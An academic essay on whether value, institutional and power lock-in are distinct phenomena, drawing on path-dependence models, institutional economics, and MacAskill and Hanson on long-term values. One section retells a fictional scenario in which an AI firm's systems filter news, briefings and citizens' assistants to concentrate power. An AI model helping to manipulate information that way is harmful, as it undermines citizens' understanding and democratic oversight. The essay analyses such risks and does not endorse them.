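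Bellanca supports the argument with theory, three short sketches and a stylised model, so it is more a proposal about institutions than a finding. If it is right, belief and self-interest are parts of one process, and counting mechanisms is a poor way to count phenomena. It would still matter which part was weakest, because that would determine how the institution failed.

### Page's urns

Political scientists have often traced path dependence to a single source. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, describes it as a process driven by increasing returns. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, separates four causes that writers on the subject tend to run together. The kingdom's creed could illustrate all four:

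- Increasing returns: the more often people make a choice, the more it benefits them. Each class of pupils makes the next one cheaper to teach, because the schools already have the books.
- Self-reinforcement: a choice creates forces or institutions that help to sustain it. The creed creates a priesthood whose jobs depend on it.
- Positive feedback: people who make a choice benefit others who make the same one. Each convert gives the existing believers another person they can marry.
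- Lock-in: one choice becomes better than any other because enough people have already made it. Even a private doubter does best to conform.

Page uses "lock-in" much more narrowly than writers on the long-term future do. Page's term covers a doubter who conforms because everyone else does, but not a zealot who would believe even if no one else did.

Page also shows that increasing returns do not guarantee that history matters. A century ago, petrol, steam and electric cars all became cheaper to make as more people bought them, and electric cars at first outsold petrol ones. But petrol cars gained far more from growth, because people could carry petrol in a can to farms without electricity. Page thinks petrol would probably have won in almost every rerun of history. If so, its dominance does not count as lock-in under the definition Finnveden and colleagues use, since the outcome was never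 really uncertain.

He thinks early choices usually matter because they crowd out the alternatives. He imagines five customers and two keyboard designs. If each sale only makes that design more useful to other people, everyone eventually buys both designs, regardless of who buys first. If each sale instead makes the rival design less useful, the order of purchases matters. In one sequence, the first design sells three keyboards and the second sells none, while in another, the first sells one and the second two. In such a case, stopping the established design from crowding out its rival would keep options open more effectively than making the established design less rewarding.

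Urns show how different processes can produce the same stability. Pólya's urn gains a ball of the colour just drawn. In Page's Balancing Process, the extra ball is of the opposite colour, much as a victory for one political party can spur its opponents to greater effort. Suppose that both urns start with one red ball and one blue, and that the first three draws all come up red:

| Draw | Pólya's urn before the draw | Chance of red | Balancing urn before the draw | Chance of red |
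|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 red, 1 blue | 1/2 | 1 red, 1 blue | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 red, 1 blue | 2/3 | 1 red, 2 blue | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3 red, 1 blue | 3/4 | 1 red, 3 blue | 1/4 |
| 4 | 4 red, 1 blue | 4/5 | 1 red, 4 blue | 1/5 |

Three reds in a row have a probability of 1/4 in Pólya's urn but only 1/24 in the balancing urn. Unlike Pólya's urn, the balancing urn always settles at the same share of red, one half.

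Now suppose that each urn has grown to 500 red balls and 500 blue. The shares barely move in either, so an observer would find them equally stable. If someone then adds 500 blue balls to each, the share of red falls to a third. In Pólya's urn, it will probably stay close to a third for good. In the balancing urn, it will rise to about 46 per cent by the time the urn holds 3,000 balls, and eventually to half.

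Page's Cascade begins with the same two balls. The person drawing puts each ball back until one colour has come up three times in a row, then removes the ball of the other colour, so every later draw gives the same result. Putting the missing ball back and restarting the process makes both outcomes equally likely again, even though this looks like the firmest lock-in of all because the rules no longer allow change. By contrast, adding one ball to a Pólya urn that holds 1,000 makes almost no difference. In a later model, from Bednar, Page and Toole's *Revised-Path Dependence* (2012), each new outcome overwrites a randomly chosen past one until all the outcomes are identical.

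The Ergodic Theorem is a general result behind these examples. Suppose a society has a finite number of possible states, the odds of moving between them never change, and it can get from any state to any other, however unlikely the route. Then its starting point makes no difference in the long run. For example, if two families compete for the throne under these conditions, the family that ruled first has no lasting advantage.

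For the first family to have a permanent effect, at least one condition must fail. The family could wipe out its rival, which would make some states unreachable. It could keep changing the rules of succession, which would alter the odds. Or precedents in its favour could pile up without limit, like the balls in Pólya's urn. A ban on changing the rules of succession would prevent the second of these, but it would not undo the killing of the rival family.

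### Different mechanisms, different routes of change

Thelen infers from this variety that institutions with different reproduction mechanisms will also change in different ways. An institution that depends on one group's power is vulnerable to a shift in the balance of power, but the same shift may not affect an institution that everyone finds useful.

Thelen also argues that institutions can change gradually, without a crisis. Beyer describes two ways she has identified in which this happens. In "layering", a group too weak to abolish an institution adds new rules alongside it. For example, new laws have fundamentally altered some countries' constitutions while leaving the original articles in place. In "conversion", new people turn an existing institution to a new purpose. German trade unions, for example, had little part in creating the country's vocational training system, but they later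 became its main supporters and changed it noticeably. Mahoney and Thelen argue in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* that such slow changes can be as important as abrupt ones.

Those in charge can resist gradual change too. Capoccia finds that some institutions give incumbents control over the timing of reform, which lets them steer, delay or prevent it. A king who alone decides when parliament meets can delay additions to the law for as long as he likes.

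Both routes make institutional lock-in harder to define. The wording of the kingdom's constitution could stay the same for a thousand years while later laws and new officials reversed its effects. The text would then be locked in even though the country was governed differently.

### The same division in Ord's dystopias

Writers on the long-term future make a similar distinction. Ord describes three kinds of dystopia, each roughly matching one of Mahoney's explanations. Undesired dystopias rest on failed coordination (utilitarian), enforced dystopias on coercion (power-based), and desired dystopias on mistaken belief (legitimation-based).

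Different changes could release people from an undesired dystopia and a desired one. If everyone in the world could make binding promises to everyone else, people in an undesired dystopia could agree to leave it together. People in a desired dystopia could do the same but would see no reason to, and might even promise one another to stay. Convincing them that the official creed is false could free them, but doing so would achieve little in an undesired dystopia, where almost everyone already wants to leave.

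The enforced dystopia is less clearly a separate kind. Its rulers may depend on keeping their subjects from acting together, since a few guards can control a crowd only if the crowd does not rush them all at once. Binding promises among the subjects would then threaten the rulers' control too. Such promises would be much less useful against guards strong enough to defeat the whole population. Whether coercion and failed coordination are the same problem therefore depends on how strong the guards are.

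In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) models a contemporary coordination failure in which people must decide whether to check an AI system's answers or rely on them. Relying on the system can make sense for each person, but when enough people do it, shared standards of knowledge decline and everyone is worse off. Hila calls this "sociotechnical lock-in" and proposes better communication and institutional norms that commit individuals to higher standards, which are fitting remedies for a coordination problem. The result comes from a model and is far smaller in scale than a dystopia. Hila also expects such patterns to shift when conditions change, so they would not count as permanent.

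### The argument for three phenomena

The research on persistence suggests an argument for treating value, institutional and power lock-in as separate phenomena:

1. Values, institutions and power have different carriers. Minds carry values, rules carry institutions, and resources such as money, weapons and followers carry power.
2. Different carriers have different reproduction mechanisms.
3. Different reproduction mechanisms have different characteristic ways of ending.
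4. Things that last through different types of mechanism, and end in different ways, are different phenomena.
5. Therefore, value, institutional and power lock-in are different phenomena.

The fourth premise is the rule that neuroscientists followed when they divided memory. The table fills in the first three for the kingdom.

| | Creed | Constitution | Ruling family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Minds | Rules | Money, weapons and followers |
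| Reproduction mechanism | Parents and priests teach it to children | People plan around it, and courts follow precedent | The family uses its resources to gain more and to weaken its rivals |
| Way of ending | Believers change their minds or stop teaching it | People stop obeying it or turn it to other uses | Rivals outgrow the family or its followers desert |

Ideas, money and rules really are different kinds of carrier. An idea can spread without leaving the person who had it first, so a missionary who converts a village still believes. But a treasury that spends a coin on the king's soldiers can't also spend it on his rival's. A constitution can remain in force while hardly anyone believes in it, as long as each official expects the others to apply it.

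The second premise is much weaker. Mahoney's four types all explain how *institutions* persist, so a single carrier can have several reproduction mechanisms. One mechanism can also sustain several carriers. A priest teaches the creed, a judge may uphold the constitution out of conviction, and a soldier may serve the royal family because he thinks its rule is God's will. Legitimation then sustains the creed, the constitution and the family's rule. Coercion could also sustain all three if the police punished heretics, unlawful officials and rebels.

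The research therefore gives good support to the claim that things persist in several ways, but it does not show that these ways match the division between values, institutions and power. Ord's dystopias suggest a different division. An enforced dystopia could lock in a creed, a constitution and a dynasty together by coercion, while one creed could last because people believed it and another because they feared the police. The better pluralist conclusion may be that lock-in divides into failed coordination, coercion and belief, each of which can preserve values, institutions or rulers.

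These kinds may need to be divided further. If every reproduction mechanism counted as a separate phenomenon, Beyer's list would give seven, and habit, the mechanism Sarigil describes, might be an eighth. Pluralists need to say when two mechanisms differ enough to count as separate phenomena. One guide is whether the same intervention would end both kinds of persistence in the same way.

### Several defences against the same forces

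A defender of the single-phenomenon view can accept nearly all of this. Belief, coercion and coordination may be different defences against the same forces, such as invasion, rebellion and new technology. Once those forces disappear, it no longer matters which defence each arrangement relied on. Similarly, a castle may survive a siege because of its walls, its garrison or its stores of food. An attacker needs to know which, but if the besieging army goes home, the castle stands in any case. Some economists see a similar unity in path dependence. Graebner-Radkowitsch and Kapeller, in *Path Dependence*, think the different theories of it can be combined into one general mechanism.

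Things can end without being attacked, contrary to what the comparison assumes. A castle can collapse because nobody mends the roof, the well that lowers its own water table eventually fails, and a creed can die out because parents no longer bother to teach it. To cover these cases, the single-phenomenon view must count every failure of upkeep as a force for change. Its list of forces would then include the failure of each reproduction mechanism, so the supposed common cause would contain the same differences between mechanisms.

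The possibility of further change can keep institutions stable. *Institutional Change and Institutional Persistence*, by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, includes a model in which institutions persist because people fear what might follow an initial reform. For example, a kingdom's nobles might like an elected council but reject it because the council could later abolish their titles. If nothing could change after the first reform, the nobles would have no reason to block it, so the existing constitution would be less stable.

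The reply is also much weaker for the period before the disruptive forces disappear. While rebellions, inventions and deaths still occur, a creed that rests on belief and a regime that rests on fear can fail at different times and for different reasons. Anyone who wants to prevent either from becoming permanent needs to know how it persists. Value, institutional and power lock-in might become a single phenomenon once nothing can disturb them, but by then it would probably be too late to choose a remedy.

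## The case that one kind governs the others

The three kinds of lock-in could be separate phenomena and still depend on one another, perhaps in only one direction. One kind might then bring about the other two, but not the reverse. In the imaginary kingdom, a ruling family that could never fall might also fix the constitution and the creed for good, while a permanent creed might leave the family as insecure as before.

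The view that one kind of lock-in governs the other two has practical appeal, because preventing that kind would also prevent the others. Its supporters disagree about which kind that is. One kind governs the others only if making it permanent would come close to making them permanent, and the reverse is not true.

### Whoever rules chooses

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, makes the most concrete case that power governs the other kinds of lock-in. It argues that once AI systems do most of the work in the economy, the government and the army, the goals their builders give them will shape the future more than anything else. If a few people choose those goals, they could end up making all the important decisions.

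The profile includes a fictional story about how this might happen. In 2029 a company called Apex AI builds a system that matches human scientists at AI research. The American government, afraid of China, puts all the country's AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and another AI company, the council's economic models forecast collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the merged firms' systems filter the news, government briefings and the advice citizens get from their own AI assistants, so the executives no longer need to seize the council openly, though they could.

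In this story the presidency and the constitution remain and nobody bans an opinion, but the constitution no longer constrains Apex, and most citizens sincerely believe what suits the company. Stead and Hobbs also place value lock-in under power concentration in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They list it as one of five ways in which concentrated power could become entrenched, alongside, for example, a leader no longer needing a circle of generals and officials.

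Power may also determine which values are acted on, because some kinds of people are more likely to gain it. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that the people most likely to become world dictators are also more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A dictator could still reflect on moral questions or give up power, but would never have to defend a moral view to anyone who disagreed.

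The number of people in power matters too. Suppose that one person in 10,000 has some rare moral insight and would devote most of their resources to acting on it. Ten rulers picked at random would have a 0.1 per cent chance of including such a person. The chance would be about 10 per cent for a thousand rulers and 63 per cent for ten thousand, and a hundred thousand would be almost certain to include one. If most of the others cared little about how people used distant parts of space, one committed person could buy a great deal there cheaply. A varied group of rulers would also include critics who did not depend on anyone's favour.

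More rulers are not always better. If one person in a million would destroy everything given the chance, ten thousand rulers would have a 1 per cent chance of including such a person, and a million rulers would have a 63 per cent chance. The calculation also overstates the variety in large groups, because real rulers are not a random sample. A thousand people who seized power together would probably share a background and much of their outlook, and might bring little more variety than ten. Still, the argument gives the power-first view a definite prediction: concentrating power narrows the range of values that can shape the future, even before any ruler decides to make a value permanent.

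The power-first view doesn't clearly explain where power comes from. 80,000 Hours expects influence to run both ways. Control over a government makes it easier to manage what people hear, and it is easier to seize power from people who can't tell what is happening. In the story, the executives' control of information helps create their dominance. Rulers who still depend on human soldiers and clerks need to be believed, or at least obeyed, before they can make choices for others.

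### Why values might come first

The idea that good rules are useless without good people is much older than the debate about lock-in. *On the Joint Evolution of Culture and Political Institutions* (Bisin and Verdier, 2024) quotes James Madison, a principal drafter of the American constitution, who in 1788 called it "a chimerical idea" to hope that any form of government could secure liberty without virtue in the people. A constitution depends on judges to apply it and soldiers to refuse orders that break it, and they will do neither reliably unless they care about what it protects.

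MacAskill puts values first for a different reason. He claims that lasting values matter more than lasting regimes. If a single family reigned for a million years but swung between kindness and cruelty every century, we could infer very little about how its subjects lived from the fact that it survived. We could infer much more from knowing that a thousand successive families had held a creed of kindness. This is a good reason to accept MacAskill's claim, but not to think that values control regimes. The price of bread may matter more to a poor household than the size of the harvest, even though the harvest sets the price.

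Values also look less independent of power under Finnveden and colleagues' definition of global value lock-in, which concerns only the values of powerful actors. The beliefs of a billion devout subjects with no influence don't count, so the kingdom's creed is locked in globally only if nobody outside the faith can ever gain power.

This falls well short of power lock-in, because the throne can pass from family to family indefinitely as long as every family believes. But it means that value lock-in cannot be the source of secure power, since value lock-in already includes a restriction on who holds power.

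### Rules that make rulers

The economist Douglass North is the usual starting point for the third version. According to *Democracy, Democratization, Institutions and Inequality* (2025), a commentary on Nobel-winning research about institutions, North argued in 1990 that institutions such as secure property rights are fundamental drivers of economic performance and political outcomes. On this view, the kingdom's law of succession determines who becomes king, and its property law determines which nobles have the wealth to oppose him. Rules can also create their own defenders, as when extractive institutions concentrate wealth and power in a few hands and give those few a strong reason to resist any reform that would let more people take part in politics.

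People may even learn what to value from the rules they live under. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, a paper on which values AI systems should have, observe that where corruption is common, people often regard bribery and favouritism as ordinary ways of getting things done. They cite North for the claim that large-scale cooperation requires predictable rules. Yet their main argument starts from the claim that societies thrive or fail on the merits of their values. The claims about rules and values are compatible, but together they give no reason to treat either as more fundamental.

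Medieval Italy offers some evidence that an institution can shape values for centuries. Several Italian cities won independence from the Holy Roman Empire and governed themselves. Bisin and Verdier cite work by Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales that links this independence to the cities' prosperity centuries later, arguably through civic capital, the shared habits and beliefs that help people cooperate for the common good. Parents passed these on to their children, and newcomers picked them up. The values outlived the institution, since most of these cities lost their self-government long ago, so an institution might give rise to values that persist without it.

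The American case that MacAskill describes is just as hard to assign to one kind. He thinks the founders may turn out to have steered the far future, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and the resulting world order includes AI-enforced institutions based on their liberal ideals. The founders' beliefs came first, but they needed a constitution to carry them, and the constitution would need an American victory, which liberal ideals do not guarantee.

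### How an elite can buy back what a reform takes away

Someone making a verbal argument chooses where to begin, and whatever comes first tends to look like the cause. Formal models are useful here because building one requires specifying who acts, in what order, and who responds to what.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, model a contest between a small elite and a much larger body of citizens. They separate de jure power, which political institutions allocate, from de facto power, which groups have because of their wealth, their weapons or their ability to organise. Each period runs as follows:

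1. Society starts as either a democracy or a non-democracy. Democracy gives the citizens a fixed bonus in power.
2. Members of both groups decide how much to spend on informal power, for example on bribes, party capture or paramilitaries.
3. Chance determines how well the citizens manage to organise.
4. The stronger group chooses the rules for the labour market now and the political system for the next period. The elite would choose repressed wages and non-democracy, and the citizens would choose competitive wages and democracy.

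The citizens spend nothing, because each would pay the full cost of a contribution and receive only a small part of the benefit. Members of the elite are few and each gains far more from cheap labour, so they do spend. Each keeps spending until one more coin would bring exactly one coin's worth of expected benefit.

With or without democracy, an elite that wins gets the profits from cheap labour today and the advantage of starting the next period without democracy. If a coin also buys as much informal power in a democracy as elsewhere, the elite will spend just enough more in a democracy to offset the extra power that democracy gives citizens. For example, if one coin buys one unit of power, a hundred rich families who each spend five coins without democracy get 500 units. If democracy then gives citizens a bonus of 200 units, each family spends seven coins. The elite's 700 units minus the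 citizens' 200 leaves 500, so its chance of winning is the same as before.

This complete offset, which Acemoglu and Robinson call invariance, depends on special assumptions. If democracy makes bribes or threats less effective, the elite recovers only part of what it lost, and the citizens are better off than before. Rising costs of influence would also prevent a full offset. A partial offset holds under a wider range of assumptions, and it is enough to show that changing an institution need not change who gets their way.

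Their main historical case is the American South. After the Civil War the United States abolished slavery and gave former slaves the vote, which on paper transferred a great deal of power to them. Yet the South mostly kept its large plantations and its poorly paid, uneducated workforce, and remained relatively poor until the middle of the twentieth century. Landowners kept wages low by limiting competition for workers and making it hard for workers to move. They and their allies also drove black voters out of politics through disenfranchisement, intimidation and lynching. More effective reforms took almost a century.

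Acemoglu and Robinson had pointed out in an earlier article that the usual explanations of persistence do not fit such a case. Sunk investments and the difficulty of coordinating a switch can explain why one arrangement survives, such as the QWERTY keyboard, but not how a whole economic order survives while the institutions beneath it change. In the South, other forms of coercion replaced slavery. *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas* gives examples from Latin America as well.

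So far this favours the power-first view, but in the same model democratic institutions can also lock themselves in if they give citizens a large enough bonus. Increasing the bonus at first makes citizens worse off, because the elite has more to lose from democracy and so spends more to avoid it and controls politics more often. Once the bonus is large enough, however, citizens would win even with the worst luck if the elite spent nothing. The elite may then give up, which makes democracy permanent. For some values of the bonus, it may instead keep fighting, and which outcome occurs can depend on what everyone expects.

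Acemoglu and Robinson use England's Glorious Revolution of 1688 as their example of a reform that went far enough. It removed the Stuart king, strengthened Parliament, and abolished trading monopolies and other privileges that had been sources of informal power. The Southern reforms, by contrast, let the landowners keep their land. The comparison suggests that new formal rules change who holds power only when the reform also reaches the rulers' sources of income, though two cases chosen to illustrate a model are weak evidence for it.

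Democracy can also survive without giving citizens the policies they want. In a second version of the model, overthrowing the political system takes more power than setting economic policy. The elite then spends heavily on informal power in a democracy, both to influence policy now and because it might bring the system down. Under some assumptions, the elite secures repressed wages more often in a democracy than in a non-democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson call this captured democracy. A historian could classify the same case as institutional lock-in based on its constitution, or as lasting elite power based on its wages.

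The simple view that power governs the other kinds of lock-in explains less well the cases that Acemoglu and Robinson leave for future research. After independence in parts of Africa, and in some Latin American countries such as Bolivia and Mexico, new elites replaced the old ones and then adopted the worst practices of their predecessors. Their model cannot produce this pattern, because the same elite and the same citizens face each other throughout.

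### When culture pushes back

People's values never change in the 2008 model, so it is a poor test of the claim that values come first. Bisin and Verdier let values change along with institutions. Their society also has an elite and a civil society, and one of the two groups contains people with two different cultural traits. Institutions determine how much weight the government gives to each group, and culture is the share of people with each trait.

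Governments in the model choose policies without allowing for how people will react to them. For instance, they tax too much and discourage work. Society corrects such mistakes by shifting political weight to the group with the better incentive to avoid them. Parents try to pass their own cultural trait to their children, and they try harder when current policy makes that trait more valuable. A shift in political weight therefore changes policy, policy changes what parents teach, and the children's values affect where political weight moves next.

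Culture and institutions are *complements* if this loop reinforces the original shift and *substitutes* if it counteracts it. Bisin and Verdier measure the loop's effect with a cultural multiplier, which compares the full effect of an institutional change with its effect if culture had stayed the same. Suppose that a reform gives workers 10 points of political weight, that each point raises the share of workers with some trait by half a point, and that each point of that share adds another 0.4 of a point to workers' weight. Each gain then produces a further gain a fifth as large, so the total is 10 + 2 + 0.4 and so on, or 12.5 points. If each point of that share instead reduces workers' weight by 0.4 of a point, the total is 10 − 2 + 0.4 and so on, or about 8.3.

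| Response of culture | Final shift in political weight | Cultural multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 0 |
| Complements, with a fifth returning each round | 12.5 points | +0.25 |
| Complements, with half returning each round | 20 points | +1 |
| Substitutes, with a fifth lost each round | 8.3 points | −0.17 |

If each round produced a bigger change than the one before, the shift would keep growing until society reached an extreme, such as one group having all the political weight or one trait displacing the other. Complements can therefore lock in a culture and a political order together. Substitutes can also produce stability. If further changes in the culture and in the political order each bring diminishing returns as well, substitutes return society to a balance after a small disturbance, much as Page's balancing urn returns to half red and half blue.

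Bisin and Verdier work through a society of each type. In the first, the elite consists of aristocrats, who value leisure and live off taxes on workers, and bourgeois, who work. The bourgeois want to give workers some control over taxation, because workers who expect low taxes produce more. Once taxes fall, aristocratic parents have less to gain from teaching their children to value leisure. The aristocracy shrinks, and the remaining elite becomes even more willing to share power.

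But this process may never start. If the elite is powerful enough to tax workers down to bare survival, higher taxes no longer discourage work, because people have to work harder just to eat. The elite then has little to gain from reform, and the society can stay extractive permanently. Whether it does depends on its initial distribution of power and share of bourgeois, so of two countries with identical constitutions, one could stay extractive and the other not because their elites had different tastes.

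For some societies near the boundary between these outcomes, a political shock is more likely than a cultural one to tip them towards democracy, while for others a change in the elite's culture would work better. A country far from the boundary would respond to neither. Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, describes a similar sensitivity in periods of disruption, when small existing differences can have amplified effects on the path institutions take.

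The second society has a caste of officials who skim money from public spending. Some workers have a civic culture, which leads them to volunteer and to watch the officials. When workers gain political weight, civic culture tends to spread. But once enough people are watching the officials, workers need less formal power to prevent abuses, and political weight shifts back towards the officials. Good values here partly replace good institutions, and the reverse can also happen. Bisin and Verdier cite Guiso and Pinotti's finding that civic capital declined in southern Italy after the electoral reform of 1912 gave more people the vote.

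The relationship between culture and institutions can even change within one society. In the first example, they are complements on the way to democracy, each reinforcing the other, but substitutes in the extractive state where workers barely survive. Once democracy is established, the mix of traits in the elite no longer affects political weight. If both groups contain two cultures, with complements in one group and substitutes in the other, power and culture can cycle endlessly, as the numbers of foxes and rabbits do.

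Other models reach firmer results by studying a narrower question. *Culture, Institutions & the Long Divergence* (Bisin, Rubin and colleagues, 2024) examines why some states became theocratic and others secular. It finds that what people pass on to their children reinforces whichever direction the institutions are taking. In this model culture and institutions are complements, and neither alone explains the outcome.

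None of these models can rank all three kinds. Bisin and Verdier define institutions as the relative political power of the two groups, so a new constitution and a new ruling class look the same in their equations. The 2008 model separates rules from informal power but holds everyone's desires constant. A full test of whether one kind governs the others would need a model in which rules, rulers and values can each change independently.

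### The same beliefs can serve different rulers

The kingdom's creed might teach that subjects must obey the king and that God hates injustice. Court priests could stress the first doctrine to defend the throne, and rebels could stress the second to attack it. Both would be sincere, and neither would need to add to the scriptures.

*Culture, Institutions, and Social Equilibria* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2025) builds a general framework around this flexibility. It treats culture as a repertoire of attributes that people can combine into different configurations. A configuration gives actions a social meaning, helps people coordinate and justifies a political order. An attribute's meaning depends on the other attributes around it and on who holds power, so obedience might support a monarchy in one configuration and a republic of laws in another.

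In this framework, culture can follow politics, because people recombine what they already believe when power shifts. It can also limit politics. Acemoglu and Robinson explain that a culture's attributes and the possible connections between them determine which institutions are feasible. In a fluid culture, attributes combine so freely that people can justify almost any new regime, so values would tend to follow power. A rigid culture allows few combinations, and a ruler who wanted something else would have trouble making it legitimate.

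Value lock-in is therefore as hard to identify as the lock-in of a constitution whose wording outlasts its effects. The kingdom could keep every doctrine of its creed for ten thousand years while its priests used them to justify slavery in one age and abolition in the next. Someone who hoped to secure the future by fixing a list of approved values would not control how later generations combined and applied them.

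### A constitution whose survival depends on belief

One kind of persistence can strongly affect another without governing it. Suppose the kingdom's constitution has a 5 per cent chance of falling in any decade while the public shares its values, and a 30 per cent chance once the public no longer does. Its expected life is 200 years with shared values and about 33 without them.

In practice, the public's beliefs would change. If the public starts out sharing the constitution's values but has a 10 per cent chance of losing them for good at the end of each decade, the constitution would last about 91 years on average. If the public could never lose those values, the average would more than double, to 200 years. Even then, the constitution would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, because invasions and palace coups can succeed whatever the public believes. For it to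 last a million years on average, its risk of falling in any decade would have to drop from 5 per cent to 0.001 per cent.

The dependence could easily run the other way at the same time. Perhaps the creed has a 10 per cent chance of dying out in any decade while the constitution keeps it in schools, and a 40 per cent chance without that support. A permanent constitution would then give the creed an expected life of 100 years instead of 25. Someone who saw only these figures would conclude that institutions come first, just as someone who saw only the earlier set would conclude that values do.

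Both sets of figures rest on the assumption that each kind protects the other. The society with the corrupt officials is a reason to doubt this, because its civic-minded workers watch the officials so closely that they let some of their own formal power lapse. If the constitution's survival depends on people caring about their formal rights, a public with excellent values might put it at greater risk.

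Bisin and Verdier find evidence of substitutes in studies of the Kuba Kingdom in seventeenth-century Central Africa and of rubber extraction in the Congo Free State. They read Melissa Dell's study of forced mining labour in Peru and Bolivia, a system that began in the sixteenth century, as suggesting complements. No study of such long-lasting effects has yet estimated the size of the multipliers, so nobody knows whether these interactions are usually strong enough to carry a society to an extreme.

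Informal power did most to determine what happened in the South after the Civil War, and self-government seems to have come first in the Italian cities, so each version of the middle position may be right about some places and periods. But the position fails as a general account of lock-in, because rulers, rules and beliefs influence one another, and making one more secure can make another less secure.

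## Whether removing causes of change makes things stay still

The case for a common cause assumes that a society stops changing once the forces for change have gone. MacAskill's molten glass, in the passage that Crooked Timber quotes, behaves this way, setting as it loses heat and then keeping its shape without help. A heated room in winter can be just as steady, but because a thermostat turns up the heating whenever the temperature drops. If lock-in often works like the heated room, the loss of forces for change explains only part of it. Some of those forces may even have been correcting changes, as the thermostat does.

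### Fewer shocks, stronger correction, no alternative

The kingdom's ruling family could keep the throne for a thousand years in three ways. The plots and invasions that used to threaten it might stop. They might continue as before, while secret police break up every plot and an army repels every invasion. Or the family might wipe out every other house with a claim, leaving nobody else to crown.

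Only the end of the plots and invasions removes causes of change. The police and the army add resistance to change, and the family needs them for as long as its enemies keep plotting or trying to invade.

Lists of disappearing forces tend to mix these cases. Karnofsky includes "chaos" among the sources of instability that technology could reduce, meaning a government's limited ability to monitor its society and intervene in it. Reducing chaos therefore means giving the government more control. In one of his examples of lock-in, a virtual world's program resets it whenever a key feature changes. The inhabitants could still start revolutions, but the program would undo them. Finnveden and colleagues likewise expect a dominant institution to monitor outsiders, at least closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power or leaving to settle space.

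Digital error correction also works by undoing changes. In its simplest form, a system keeps several copies of its data and corrects any that differ from the majority. Suppose that the kingdom's priests keep three copies of the creed, and that each copy has a 1 per cent chance per year of picking up the same mistake. If the priests compare the copies every year and correct any that disagrees with the other two, there is about a 3 per cent chance that the mistake will become the majority version within a century. If they never compare them, there is a 70 per cent chance that most copies will be wrong by then, which is worse than the 63 per cent risk for a single copy. Each copy is equally likely to pick up the mistake in both cases, so the whole benefit comes from the yearly repairs. With repairs, adding copies reduces the risk exponentially, which is why Finnveden and colleagues think digital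 data could survive unchanged for billions of years.

Removing the alternatives may take less upkeep, but some can come back. Unlike an extinct family, a forgotten heresy can return, because someone can always think of it again. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could keep even incoherent values stable by preventing progress in philosophy. Nobody would then encounter the argument that exposed the incoherence, but the institution would have to keep suppressing that argument.

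### Hanson on immortality and takeover

The economist Robin Hanson challenged MacAskill's account in *What We Owe the Future* in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. MacAskill expects values to last partly because AI systems need never die. Hanson replies that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal too, yet their values often change greatly. Software is also immortal, he adds, but it "consistently rots". A reader objected that firms do age, because founders leave and trade secrets get lost. If so, some of their changes may come from turnover that immortality would end. But Hanson also points out that individuals change their values during their lives, and the reader's objection doesn't apply to them.

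Hanson also complains that MacAskill mixes up two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and prevents any deviation. In the other, many rivals keep competing until the fittest values become the most common. Values settle in both, but only the takeover settles them by ending competition. Competition can therefore settle values as well as change them.

### When cultures stop competing

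In his later work, Hanson treats competition between cultures as the thermostat that corrects drift. *Our Big Oops*, also on Overcoming Bias, is about norms that people find hard to change individually. A weaver can try a better loom alone, but a family can hardly change how many children its neighbours expect a respectable couple to have. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2024, explains the biological analogy. Hanson holds that selection between species does more to produce useful adaptations than selection within them, and that the same is true of cultures.

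He compares a culture to a car, which stays on the road only if the driver steers well enough for its speed and for the bends and bumps. He argues that conditions were favourable three hundred years ago, when the world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease tested them often. Neighbours quickly replaced a culture that drifted into harmful habits. The human population took about a thousand years to double, so the environment changed slowly.

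Since then, those cultures have given way to a few hundred national ones and then to a single dominant elite culture. Cultures hardly ever die now, the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who push for big changes in norms, mostly for reasons unrelated to survival. Hanson concludes that norms are probably drifting. The drift is partly random and partly a predictable return to the habits of foragers, with more leisure and promiscuity and less religion and war.

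If Hanson is right, ending competition could make values change faster while making power more stable. Suppose hostile neighbours surround the kingdom. They threaten the ruling family, but they also limit how far the creed can drift, because a kingdom that came to despise soldiers would soon be conquered. A world government would remove both the threat and the limit, so the family would be safer but the creed could drift further. MacAskill is right that no conqueror could then impose a foreign creed. Whether values would change more or less overall depends on whether conquest mainly replaced stable creeds or eliminated those that had drifted.

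This kind of selection keeps the typical culture stable by destroying particular cultures. When neighbours absorb a village, it loses its own values, even if the absorption helps keep the region's values stable. Hanson's claim is therefore about the values of the world as a whole, which are also what most writers on lock-in care about.

The evidence for drift is weaker than the argument. Hanson considers falling fertility the most plausible example, and also suggests rising mental illness and excessive regulation, but all of these could have other causes. Readers of Overcoming Bias objected that ideas compete by spreading from mind to mind, so selection can work without cultures dying. One of them wrote that slavery went out of fashion with few deaths. Hanson could answer that a norm can spread without helping its holders to survive, which is what he means by drift. Other readers thought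 that the rise of China and the splintering of the internet were already breaking up the single elite culture. Hanson replied that such trends fluctuate, but that the movement towards integration over centuries is unmistakable.

### A simple model of shocks and pull

A formula can define the difference between shocks and correction precisely, but it is only an illustration, because nobody has measured these quantities for a real society.

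Let *x* be how much the kingdom's people value military discipline, on a scale where 0 is the level that best helps the kingdom survive. That level is the target. Random events push *x* up or down by a typical amount *s* per period, while selection pulls it back towards the target with strength *k*. If both act continuously, *x* settles into a band around the target, with a long-run spread of

spread = *s* / √(2*k*)

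The spread is a standard deviation, so *x* is within that distance of the target about two thirds of the time. With *s* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, the spread is 1. Halving the shocks reduces it to 0.5, and so does making the pull four times as strong. Someone who knew only that *x* had stayed within a narrow band could not tell whether the kingdom had small shocks or a strong pull back to the target.

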